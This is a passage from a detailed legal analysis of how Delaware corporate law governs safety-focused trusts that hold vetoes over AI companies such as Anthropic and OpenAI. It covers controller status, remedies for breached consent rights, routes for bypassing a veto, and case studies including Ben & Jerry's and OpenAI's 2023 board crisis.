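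Stockholders challenged the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it on 27 February 2026. As Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains, the court decided two questions. It held that the safe harbours did not unconstitutionally strip the Court of Chancery of its power to do equity, and that the legislature could apply the law to claims that had already arisen. WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) concludes that the legislature may set the standards for reviewing controllers' transactions. Neither question required the court to define "managerial authority", the term that matters most for an investor with several vetoes.

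### Four holders

| Holder | Majority of votes | Chooses most directors | A third of the votes plus managerial authority | Controlling stockholder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust with one share and only a veto | No | No | No | No |
| Trust that elects a board majority | Yes, for those seats | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Founders' company with 50.1% of general votes | Yes | Depends on the charter | Probably | Almost certainly |
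| Investor with 35% and operational vetoes | No | No | Has the votes, but its authority is open to dispute | Probably not |

The trust with only a veto is in the best legal position of the four. Under *Superior Vision*, its refusal alone would not have made it a controller, and the 2025 definition seems to settle the point. The Class S trust has only a veto.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appears to be a controlling stockholder because its Class T share elects a majority of the board, even though it has no economic stake and no vote on most matters. The OpenAI Foundation also appears to be one, because it appoints the whole board of OpenAI's business, but it has a large financial stake as well. If the Foundation sold assets to the company, for example, a court would have an obvious conflict of interest to examine.

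The Anthropic founders' company could argue that it isn't a controller because its 50.1% of the general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The argument is weak, since the definition is based on votes in general elections of directors, not the number of seats those votes fill. If the argument fails, Anthropic has two controlling stockholders, each able to block some of what the other wants.

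The investor with 35% is the hardest case. A veto over the budget or senior appointments lets it influence how managers run the company, and enough such vetoes might amount to managerial authority. When Laster first ruled on the founder's vetoes at Moelis, he thought a board that needed approval for nearly everything was no longer really in charge. But this investor can't replace the directors, as a majority owner can, and a few vetoes are probably not equivalent to that power. If the company issued more stock and the investor's share of the votes fell to 33%, just below the one-third threshold, its vetoes would no longer raise the question of control.

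Anthropic also describes itself in its draft prospectus as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq uses this term, which is distinct from "controlling stockholder", when one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Controlled companies are exempt from certain requirements about independent directors, but the status doesn't determine who owes fiduciary duties. An investor with 35% of the votes who ran a company could be a controlling stockholder under section 144 without making it a controlled company on Nasdaq.

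### What a mission-bound trust would owe

A trust with only a veto probably owes the stockholders no fiduciary duties, although its trustees must follow the trust's founding document. Stockholders could revive the argument from the Moelis case that anyone who takes over part of the board's power also takes on its duties. They could also accuse the trust of helping directors breach their duties, but a trust that stops directors from acting is rarely helping them commit a breach.

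A trust that elects most of the board faces more legal risk because it is a controller whenever it acts, including when it uses a veto. Its duties are still narrower than a director's. Delaware courts generally let a controller withhold its votes, or use them to defend the status quo, without justifying itself. Refusing to approve a looser safety policy fits that description fairly well, but removing the directors who voted for the policy does not.

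The Court of Chancery dealt with such a removal in a 2024 decision about the retailer Sears Hometown. Its majority owner, Eddie Lampert, had removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a plan to liquidate much of the business. The court held that a controller who uses his votes to change a company's course must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert met this standard because he reasonably believed the liquidation would destroy value. A trust that removed two directors for dropping a safety test might not be able to claim a similar belief, because it could believe the model was dangerous and still accept that releasing it would make stockholders richer.

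In an ordinary corporation, a controlling stockholder that used its power to favour a mission over profit would have a serious legal problem. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that craigslist's two controlling stockholders, who were also directors, had adopted to protect the classified-ads site's public-service culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit company could not put such a mission ahead of stockholder value. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors may accept lower profits for the sake of the stated purpose. The statute gives directors this freedom but doesn't address whether a controlling stockholder has it too. Still, it would be strange to hold a trust liable for choosing directors who follow the charter.

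*Control and Its Discontents* (2025) proposes going further and freeing controllers from fiduciary duties when they act as stockholders, except in transactions such as buyouts that force out the minority. Courts would instead examine whether the controller had distorted the board's decision and whether directors had favoured the controller over the company. The trust could then remove directors freely, but their replacements would still have to decide for themselves whether to restore the test.

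Money damages are now harder to win because the 2025 law protects controlling stockholders from liability for carelessness alone. The stockholders would have to show disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit. Suppose the trust's intervention delayed a release by six months and cost the company $2 billion in profit. If the trustees had evidence that the test mattered and gained nothing themselves, the size of the loss alone should not make the trust liable. The stockholders would have a much better case if a trustee advised a competitor that released its own model during the delay.

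Even the trustees' pay can create a conflict. If the company pays their fees, a controlling trust is dealing with the company it controls whenever it asks for higher fees. Disinterested directors can approve the fees under the safe harbour, and the trustees would be wise not to discuss them while a request for consent is pending.

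## Remedies when a company acts without the required consent

A company can ignore a veto. If an AI developer loosened its safety policy without asking the trust, or released a model the trust had refused to approve, the trust would have to go to court. The remedies available would depend largely on when the trust found out.

| When the holder finds out | What it can ask for | What it must show | Main obstacle |
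|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | An injunction, which forbids the act | A probable breach, harm that money can't repair, and a balance of harms in its favour | The cost of delay to the company |
| Soon afterwards | A declaration that the act is invalid, or rescission, which reverses it | That the clause covered the act and the holder didn't consent | The holder's own delay, or outsiders who relied on the act |
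| Once nobody can reverse the act | Damages | A breach and a loss that a court can value | A holder with no financial stake has lost no money |

### Stopping the company in time

The trust can sue in its own name because the company is about to violate a right attached to the trust's share. Members of the public ordinarily can't sue, even though the safety policy is meant to protect them. They depend on the trust or, at OpenAI, the two attorneys general to enforce it.

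The trust would normally ask the Court of Chancery for a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are until trial. If the release is only days away, the court can issue a temporary restraining order first, after a quicker look at the evidence.

A court may refuse an injunction even when it thinks a company has probably breached a consent right. The hedge fund Fletcher owned preferred stock in ION Geophysical, which sells technology to oil and gas producers. The stock let Fletcher veto any security issued by a wholly owned ION subsidiary. In October 2009, a subsidiary issued a $10 million convertible note to the Bank of China without Fletcher's consent. As Strine (2013) recounts in *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corporation*, the court thought in March 2010 that this had probably violated the veto, but it refused an injunction because the balance of harms weighed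 against granting one and damages could be an adequate remedy. Two months later, the court ruled that ION had breached the clause.

A safety trust should have a stronger argument than Fletcher did that damages are inadequate, because it has no financial stake and money can't make up for a dangerous release. Its argument may be weaker on the balance of harms, because the harm it fears would mostly fall on the public and might never happen, while the company could calculate its losses from each week of delay. A charter can help by stating that the veto exists to protect the public from catastrophic harm, which would make it hard for the company to argue that such harm is no concern of the trust.

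The trust may also need money at the start of the case, because the court's rules require a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post security, which compensates the company if the order turns out to be wrong. If a month's delay would cost an AI company $300 million, it could ask for security on that scale, which few trusts could provide. The charter can propose a nominal amount in advance, but the judge would still set the final figure.

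### Void and voidable acts

If the company has already acted, the trust will ask the court to declare the act invalid. The company may answer that the trust waited too long (laches) or knew about the change and went along with it (acquiescence). These defences can save a voidable act, which stands until someone successfully challenges it, but not a void act, which never had any effect.

*STAAR Surgical v. Waggoner* (1991) shows how harsh it can be to treat stock as void. STAAR's chief executive had guaranteed the company's debts in return for the preferred stock whose extra votes the Delaware Supreme Court struck down in 1990. He also claimed the right to vote the common stock he had received by converting preferred shares. The Court of Chancery found that the board had never formally adopted the resolution creating the preferred stock, but thought that fairness still entitled him to the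 common stock. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the common stock was void because the preferred stock was void, and that courts could not validate it on grounds of fairness.

Under the 2026 *Moelis* decision, far fewer corporate acts are void, because a challenger now has to show that the company had no lawful way to reach the same result. Laster, a trial judge, finds it hard to see how *STAAR* remains good law, since the company in that case could have issued the same stock by taking the right steps, but the Supreme Court has not expressly overruled it.

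A policy change that breaches a consent right looks voidable on this test, because the company could have made it lawfully with the trust's consent. But the Supreme Court also said that void acts include those "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter", if no authority for them is implied. A clause that forbids a change unless the trust agrees seems to fit that description. The trust could argue that its refusal closed the only lawful route, and the company could reply that it might have persuaded the trust. No court seems to have settled the point. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* finds similar uncertainty about bylaws that require advance notice from stockholders.

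Until a court decides whether an unapproved change is void or voidable, trustees should assume it is only voidable and should object in writing as soon as they learn of it.

### Clauses that declare an act void

Some drafters try to avoid the problem by writing that any act without consent is "void". The leading cases on such wording concern LLCs, whose rules come mainly from a contract between their owners.

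CompoSecure, which makes metal payment cards, signed a sales agreement with CardUX and later tried to get out of it. CompoSecure's LLC agreement made certain "Restricted Activities" void without specified approvals, and the company argued that the sales agreement was one of them. The Court of Chancery held that the sales agreement was voidable and that CompoSecure had ratified it by its conduct. The judgment against CompoSecure was nearly $17 million, including unpaid commissions and legal fees, according to Justia's *Composecure, L.L.C. v. Cardux, LLC, et al* (2018). The Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the word "void" would rule out such ratification if the sales agreement was a restricted activity. The Court of Chancery later found that it wasn't, so CompoSecure had to pay.

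In the XRI case, the word "void" changed the result. Gregory Holifield, a part-owner of XRI, transferred his units to a company called Blue, in breach of XRI's LLC agreement. According to Hogan Lovells' *XRI Investment Holdings v. Holifield*, XRI knew that he wanted to use the units to raise money, helped him work out how, and said nothing about the transfer for years. The trial court found that XRI had acquiesced, but the defence failed because the agreement called such transfers void. Justia's *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC* reports that the Supreme Court upheld that result in 2023 but reversed the part of the judgment that had stopped XRI from recovering damages.

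Trustees could easily behave as XRI did. They might attend a briefing, hear that the company has dropped a test, and say nothing while it spends a year building products on the new rule. If the change is voidable, they could lose the case because of their silence. A clause that made the change incurably void would protect the trust's claim even if the trustees had stayed silent.

Delaware has since weakened that protection for LLCs. Under the older law, the statutory procedure for ratifying void acts did not cover ratification by conduct, according to Cantey Hanger's *Delaware Overhauls LLC Law* (2025). The legislature changed this in 2025, and Young Conaway's *Delaware Transactional & Corporate Law Update* (2025) says the new rule authorises implied ratification. Laster goes further and says that, because of the legislature's change, a contract can no longer make an act incurably void.

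The LLC procedure also poses a risk to a veto holder. According to McCarter & English's *Recent Amendments to Delaware Alternative Entity Statutes*, the people who can ratify an act include those who could amend the LLC agreement to permit it. If an AI developer is organised as an LLC and its other owners can amend the safety clause without the trust's consent, they can presumably also ratify a breach of that clause.

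Void clauses can also help people the drafter never meant to protect. CompoSecure relied on its own failure to get approvals as a reason not to pay. In *Gower v. Trux, Inc. et al* (Fioravanti, 2026), the founder of a trucking-technology company accepted about $5.8 million for his shares, then later asked the court to declare the sale void because it had violated a stockholder agreement. A safety clause should therefore void only the unapproved change to the policy. If it also voided every contract to supply the model, the company could use its own breach to get out of its obligations to customers.

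### Sections 124, 204 and 205

These cases apply only partly to corporations. A trust's charter clause could copy U.S. Steel's wording, which makes any act without consent void from the start, but the DGCL has its own rules on invalid acts.

Under section 124, an act isn't invalid merely because the corporation lacked the capacity or power to do it. Someone can raise the lack of power only in certain proceedings:

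- a stockholder's suit to stop the act;
- a suit against the responsible directors or officers, by the company or on its behalf;
- a proceeding by the attorney general.

In a stockholder's suit, the court can set aside a contract if every party to it is before the court and the result would be fair. It can also award those parties compensation for their losses, but not for the profits they expected.

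Section 124 favours a holder that owns a share and sues early, which is another reason not to give a veto to a nonprofit that owns no stock. If a trust sues late, the company could argue that the section overrides the word "void" in the charter. The trust's best answer is probably that the company always had the power to change its policy and lacked only the authorisation.

Section 204 lets a company ratify an act after a failure of authorisation, meaning that the company didn't properly approve it. Under the procedure described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Sections 204 and 205 of Delaware Corporation Law*, the board adopts a resolution that identifies the act, its date and the defect. Stockholders must also vote if the act required their vote when the company took it, or would require it at ratification. A board that had skipped the trust's class vote would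 therefore still need that vote to ratify the act. But the section doesn't require approval from a class with no shares outstanding, so the trust must keep its share to keep this protection.

Section 205 lets the Court of Chancery rule on the validity of a defective act if the company, any director or any stockholder applies. The court can consider whether anyone would be harmed, and Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* notes that the court can also modify or waive the ratification process. In theory, then, a judge could approve a policy change that the trust never accepted.

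Later ratification seems unlikely to cure the missing consent if the trust actually refused it. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), a company went ahead with a financing although its majority common stockholder had withdrawn his consent, and years later it tried to ratify the deal. The Court of Chancery allowed his challenge to continue, reasoning that the statute cures failures to authorise an act properly but doesn't cover an act that the stockholders deliberately declined to authorise. A trust should therefore put each refusal in writing, because if it merely fails to answer, the company could more easily describe the missing consent as an oversight.

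Delaware Code's *Proceedings regarding validity of defective corporate acts and stock* generally gives the trust only 120 days to challenge a ratification. The limit doesn't apply if the trust should have received notice of the ratification and didn't.

### What a lost veto is worth

The Fletcher case went to trial over what ION owed for ignoring the veto, and Fletcher claimed $78 million. The veto covered only a $40 million bridge loan, meant to keep ION operating until it completed a deal with BGP, a Chinese state-owned company. Fletcher had no veto over that deal, in which BGP was to contribute between $195 million and $245 million.

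Strine tried to work out what the two sides would have agreed if ION had asked for consent just before it announced the deal. Fletcher argued that ION was desperate and would have paid anything. Strine gave several reasons for doubting this:

- BGP would have had to accept any payment to Fletcher.
- ION's existing lenders could have blocked the changes that Fletcher wanted in its preferred stock.
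- With their help, ION could have restructured the loan so that it didn't need Fletcher's consent.
- Fletcher would have gained from the BGP deal, so it had little reason to wreck it.

He concluded that Fletcher would have settled for a generous fee of the kind banks charge for consent, and awarded damages on that basis. The best guide was the fee ION's lenders had received for approving the same transaction, 0.25% of their outstanding loans. They had charged 0.75% for an earlier amendment in June 2009. The two approaches give very different figures when those rates are applied to the bridge loan.

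| Measure | Share of the loan | Amount on $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders' fee for the BGP transaction | 0.25% | $100,000 |
| Lenders' fee in June 2009 | 0.75% | $300,000 |
| Fletcher's claim | 195% | $78 million |

A veto can be worth far more if the contract sets a price for proceeding without consent. Leaf invested $30 million in the energy company Invenergy. According to Hall Approved's *Leaf Invenergy Co. v. Invenergy Renewables LLC*, Invenergy completed a $1.8 billion asset sale without obtaining Leaf's consent or buying Leaf out at an agreed multiple. The trial court awarded only nominal damages and called the sale an "efficient breach", meaning that breaking the promise had created more value than keeping it. *Not So Efficient Breach* (2019) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2019 and awarded Leaf $126 million.

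Neither approach suits a safety trust. Strine assumed that Fletcher would sell its consent for the right fee, but a trust that did so would betray its purpose. A court would have no price to estimate and no financial loss to compensate, so it might award a token sum. The charter could instead require a payment of, say, $1 billion to a charity for each unapproved release. Delaware courts refuse to enforce contractual sums that they regard as penalties, so the company would probably challenge the amount. Even if the payment were enforceable, a company expecting to earn $5 billion from the model might pay it and release the model anyway.

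Directors who knowingly break the charter risk personal liability for disloyalty. But damages normally go to the company, which may have no loss to recover if it made money from the release. Directors would probably worry more about liability if the release had ended in disaster.

### What a court can reverse

An unapproved policy change is easy to reverse, because a court can declare that the old text is still in force. What the company did under the new text is harder to remedy. Suppose the company drops a test in January, releases a model in March that would have failed it, and loses in court in June. The ruling restores the test, but by then people have been using the model for three months.

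If the company runs the model on its own computers, the court can order it to cut off access. This stops further use, but customers keep whatever they have already made with the model, which might include dangerous instructions or malicious code. If the company has published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using and copying them. An injunction binds the company and those acting with it, so it can't stop thousands of unrelated downloaders in other countries.

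If the holder of a veto over an ordinary financing hears of the deal too late, the veto loses some of its value, but the holder can still be compensated. A veto over publishing model weights is almost worthless once they are published, so the trust's practical protection comes from what the charter requires the company to do beforehand.

### Terms to write in advance

The notice period has to leave time for a lawsuit. With thirty days' notice of a release, the trustees could take ten days to consult experts and still give the court more than two weeks to hear an urgent application. With five days' notice, they would need to seek a temporary restraining order almost at once, with little evidence to support it. The notice period for publishing model weights should be longer, perhaps sixty days, because no remedy exists after publication.

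A standstill clause would help even more. If the trust sued within the notice period, the company could not act until the court had ruled on the injunction application. If the company released the model anyway, the trust could prove the breach from the timing alone, without arguing over whether the model was dangerous. To prevent abuse, the standstill could lapse after ninety days unless the court extended it.

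The charter can also state that a breach would cause irreparable harm. In a typical version, the parties to the Trux stockholder agreement agree that money alone couldn't compensate them and that they may seek injunctions, specific performance and rescission. Delaware courts usually give such statements considerable weight, though they can disregard one that the facts contradict. The facts of a safety trust's case support such a statement well. The statement doesn't settle the balance of harms, so the trust still has to explain why the benefit of delaying the company's action outweighs the harm the delay would cause.

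Specific performance is a court order that a party do what it promised. Judges are reluctant to supervise a business for years, and an order to "comply with the Safety Policy" could draw the court into every disputed test. The charter should therefore list narrower orders that the trust can request, such as restoring the earlier text, suspending access to a model, or stopping a training run until the company completes a named test.

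These remedies help a trust only if it knows what the company is planning. Months before the Bank of China loan, Fletcher suspected that ION had ignored its veto over notes issued by another subsidiary. It asked to inspect ION's records under section 220 of the DGCL, which gives stockholders a limited right to do so. ION refused, and Fletcher had to sue. Since 2025, section 220 has limited most inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so a trust often couldn't use it to get test results. A charter or contract should require the company to give the trust those results, its planned release dates and, before each release, an officer's signed statement that the company has met the policy. If that statement were false, the company would also find it hard to argue that the trust had sued too late.

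Finally, the trust has to pay its lawyers. The plaintiff's side in the Goosehead Insurance case spent 557 hours on a lawsuit that settled without a ruling on the merits. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void Corporate Acts* (2026) cites the court's remark that some junior partners charge about $1,500 an hour and some practitioners now charge around $3,000. At $1,500 an hour, 557 hours would cost $835,500. An urgent dispute about a frontier model would also need technical experts.

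Delaware courts can order a company to pay a plaintiff's lawyers when the suit benefits the company or its stockholders. The Goosehead lawyers received $950,000 although the settlement only changed governance terms. But a trust that had blocked a profitable release might struggle to show that stockholders benefited, so the charter could require the company to advance the trust's legal costs on demand, as Thomson Reuters must for its trustees. The DGCL bars charters from making stockholders pay the company's legal fees in disputes over internal affairs, but it doesn't stop a company from agreeing to pay theirs. Investors would probably want a yearly cap on the advances and a duty to repay them if a court found that the trust had sued in bad faith.

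## How a veto is bypassed, removed or left unused

A court can enforce a veto only if the company breaches it. A board that wants looser safety rules may find a lawful way around the veto, such as moving the work to a company that the veto doesn't bind or removing the special share. Often the board doesn't need a workaround because the trustees consent to the change.

### Legal routes round the clause

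A Delaware company would have at least six ways to get around the Class S trust's veto if its charter required the trust's consent to loosen the safety policy but said nothing else about the trust's rights.

| Route | Who approves it by default | Clause that closes it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving models or staff to an affiliate | The board alone, if the company wholly owns the affiliate | No transfer unless the affiliate's own charter gives the trust the same veto | Founders and staff can leave and start again elsewhere |
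| Licensing the technology | Usually the board alone | No licence of model weights or training methods unless the licensee adopts the policy and the trust can enforce that promise | Employees take their know-how with them |
| Merger | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Consent for any merger, and for loosening the policy by merger | A buyer can acquire the voting shares instead and replace the directors |
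| Reincorporation in another state | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Consent for any conversion or change of legal home | Delaware can change its own law |
| Conversion or redemption of the special share | Whoever the share's terms name | The share has no expiry date, and only the trust can agree to convert or redeem it | The trust can agree |
| Amending the trust deed | Whoever the deed names | No change to the trust's purpose, powers or choice of trustees without the consent of the trustees and an independent enforcer | Both can agree, and a court may have power to vary the trust |

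In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit moved its operating business and all its employees into a new for-profit subsidiary (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary, but a trust whose veto was only in the original company's charter would have had power only over a company that no longer trained models.

A hiring and licensing deal can also replace a merger. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss) describes deals in which a large technology company hires a startup's employees and licenses its technology, and the startup uses the fee to pay back its investors. Amazon reportedly made such a deal with Adept, Google with Character.AI, and Microsoft with Inflection. Nobody has suggested that these deals were meant to escape a safety veto, but a veto over mergers alone would not have covered any of them. A trust whose veto covered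 licences could block the licence, but it could do little about the hiring, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

Since 2022, a Delaware company has needed the approval of only a majority of its voting stock to convert into a company of another state. Even if the new charter copied the Class S clause word for word, the other state's courts would decide what it meant. A consent right over the conversion lets its holder block the move, but a company that stays in Delaware is still subject to changes in the state's law. The legislature rewrote the rules on stockholder agreements in 2024 and on controlling stockholders in 2025.

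A company can convert or redeem a special share against the holder's wishes only if the share's terms allow it, so careful drafting can rule this out. When a trust holds the share, the trust deed is easier to overlook because it is a separate document and often private. Anyone who can amend the deed can weaken the trust without changing the share, as with Anthropic's trust agreement.

### xAI gives up its public-benefit status

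Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it. No trust or nonprofit is known to have had a veto over the change, so Musk and the other owners could drop the status themselves.

The change shows how little the PBC form protects a mission when the owners no longer want it, though it doesn't show that xAI loosened any safety rule. Delaware is no stricter. Since 2020, a PBC there has been able to become an ordinary corporation by an ordinary majority vote.

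A special share can prevent this. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's charter lets the OpenAI Foundation veto any change to the company's public benefit, as well as certain mergers and sales of major assets. As long as the Foundation is willing to use these vetoes, they block several of the routes in the table, but they don't cover the Preparedness Framework.

### Why trustees consent

Anthropic chose the first five trustees of its trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, only one of the original five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained. Such short terms let trustees quietly drop a difficult colleague and give the company a regular chance to say whom it would prefer, though there may be innocent reasons for all the departures. A single term of about six years, with no reappointment,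 would suit a veto holder better because no trustee would need anyone's approval to stay.

Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives the trust a modest amount of money for expenses. A company that creates a safety veto could instead endow the trust at the start, so that the trustees never have to ask the company for money to investigate it. Fried and Reiter also report that the charter in force before the listing gave the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. Five days is barely enough time to find an independent expert, let alone get an opinion from one.

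A veto holder can have a financial reason not to use its veto even if none of its trustees owns shares. The OpenAI Foundation's directors decide which causes receive the proceeds of its stake in OpenAI, so blocking a profitable model would leave them with less to give away. Some of them also sit on the company's board, which adds to the conflict.

#### A reasonable trustee under pressure

Weiss uses the term "Alignment Stewards" for outsiders with no financial interest who receive control of an AI company to protect the public. He explains that even incorruptible stewards might give in, because investors can threaten to withhold the next round of funding, a technology company can threaten to withhold computing power, and a founder can threaten to leave.

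In his example, a startup is about to release its first product. A safety feature would make the product worth 10 units more to society but slightly less profitable. The startup's only investor threatens to cut off its money unless it releases the product at once without the feature. If the startup closes, society gets nothing.

| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Steward's choice without pressure | Steward's choice under pressure | Loss to society |
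|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release | Close down | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Close down | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the steward wants only what is best for society and gives in because a flawed product is still better than none. The investor can exploit this. A steward who always refused would be harder to threaten but would sometimes destroy a useful company.

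The example fits a young startup with one source of money. A company with large revenues and publicly traded shares is harder to cut off from funding, so its trustee could more safely refuse to give in to an investor's threat. The deed can also tell trustees to judge only whether a change weakens the policy, and not whether the company would survive a refusal. A threat to close the company then gives them no valid reason to consent, but they may have to refuse a change that would have done more good than harm.

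British ministers often let takeovers go ahead despite their golden shares, and the Reuters trustees let the Thomson family take control in 2008. In both cases the veto holders thought the deal had advantages. A safety trust would be similarly tempted to leave its veto unused whenever the company offered something useful in return for a looser rule.

#### Trustees who make mistakes

Trustees may also refuse when they should consent. Weiss distinguishes conflicts of interest from lack of competence. An outsider may have no reason to release a dangerous product, but usually understands it less well than the people who built it. If the engineers correctly say that a feature is safe, trustees may still block it because they suspect the engineers of wanting the profit.

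The risk depends on the decision. Few trustees have the technical knowledge to judge whether a new test for biological-weapons skills is as demanding as the old one. An outsider can more easily judge a proposal to drop the duty to pause when competitors are level, because the main questions concern incentives and politics.

### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company, it accepted a board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine went to independent directors, who chose their own members. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them. Their powers came from the company's articles and a shareholders' agreement, not from a special share.

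Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. The board could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity, a power close in effect to a class veto.

Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for two decades. The board says that it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open.

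The dispute became public over Israel. A businessman there, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because sales in the occupied territories were inconsistent with its values. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. Fried and Reiter argue that the board could not in practice withdraw from the territories alone, because Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location.

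At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The boycott can't explain all of this, since Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time.

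In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by permanently giving him the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The board sued, but a federal judge refused an injunction that August because the board had not shown irreparable harm. Unilever and the board settled in December, so no court made a final ruling on whether the transfer had broken the shareholders' agreement.

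In the settlement, Unilever agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond collective and to pay $5 million over two years to human-rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent, which Unilever could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024.

In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only Magnum's two appointees on the board. The former directors challenged the changes in early 2026.

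Magnum changed the rules on who could serve as a director rather than using a power to remove the directors. A safety trust's deed should therefore fix the trustees' qualifications and terms of office, and protect those rules as strongly as the rule on removal. The vague trigger also mattered. The board said its decision fell within the social mission, while Fried and Reiter think it went beyond the company's historical mission, which concerned matters like sustainable farming and charity. A veto over listed changes to a safety policy would leave trustees much less room to take up an unrelated cause.

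### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more legal power than Ben & Jerry's board because it fully controlled the for-profit business. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Worries that he was releasing products too quickly seem to have played a part, and personal conflicts may have too. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement.

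Investors and senior managers pressed the four remaining directors to bring Altman back. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

On 19 November the board named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then said that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped dismiss Altman, also signed.

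Five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, later left to start their own companies.

OpenAI's board lost because almost all of the company's employees could work elsewhere, not because of a court ruling. No charter clause could have changed that, since a company can't force its researchers to stay.

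A trust that vetoed a policy change would, at least at first, be in a better position than OpenAI's board was when it fired the chief executive in 2023. The veto would leave the chief executive, the staff and the existing rules in place. The trust could also justify its refusal by naming the test that the company wanted to drop, whereas OpenAI's directors gave the public only a general complaint about candour. But employees who own shares might still threaten to leave if the veto blocked a valuable release, and competitors would be glad to hire them.

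### Whether guardians do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can harm investors and also defeat their own mission. A company can't pay guardians according to their success, because "benefit to humanity" is harder to measure than profit. If investors can't replace them either, nothing corrects their mistakes. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicted with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count the first two as failures for both the investors and the mission.

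They leave out companies such as Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, although a trust or foundation controls each one. Those owners need dividends to pay for a school or for medical research, so they mostly want what other investors want. The good financial record of foundation-owned firms should therefore be less reassuring to an AI company.

The evidence from Ben & Jerry's supports the argument only in part. The board wanted to end sales of the ice cream in the occupied territories, but Zinger can now sell it there indefinitely. However, he did not get the English-language trademarks, and the board won money for Palestinian farmers. The board also had some success during the earlier quiet years, if its account of the Waterbury factory is right. Fried discloses that he has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

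At OpenAI, the board put the whole company at risk, and Altman stayed. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI became less safe. Some of its more cautious researchers left, but they might have left anyway, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under another chief executive.

Other critics expect guardians to do too little, because the company always needs money, partners and staff. Weiss makes a version of this argument and notes that people often cite the Altman episode to show that informal influence can make formal control nearly meaningless. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) treats the Ben & Jerry's dispute as a warning about an unchecked parent company and argues that such a parent should owe fiduciary-like duties to its mission-led subsidiary. Magnum later removed the independent directors, which fits that reading well.

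The two criticisms are compatible because both boards had enough power to start a crisis but not enough to win it. A veto avoids part of this problem, since its holder can't dismiss an executive or announce a boycott, and a refusal takes effect without anyone carrying it out. But a trust that blocks a release still needs the company to keep its staff and customers afterward.

Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom investors can remove with a "kill switch", their name for the supermajority override that Anthropic had before its listing. They think investors would rarely use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism or government action. That assumption is optimistic, because investors would bear the whole financial loss from a cancelled release but only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, and they could sincerely believe the company's claim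 that its model was safe. Gioino reports that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave guardians a role in their new companies, so even founders known for caution may think the drawbacks of guardians are too great.

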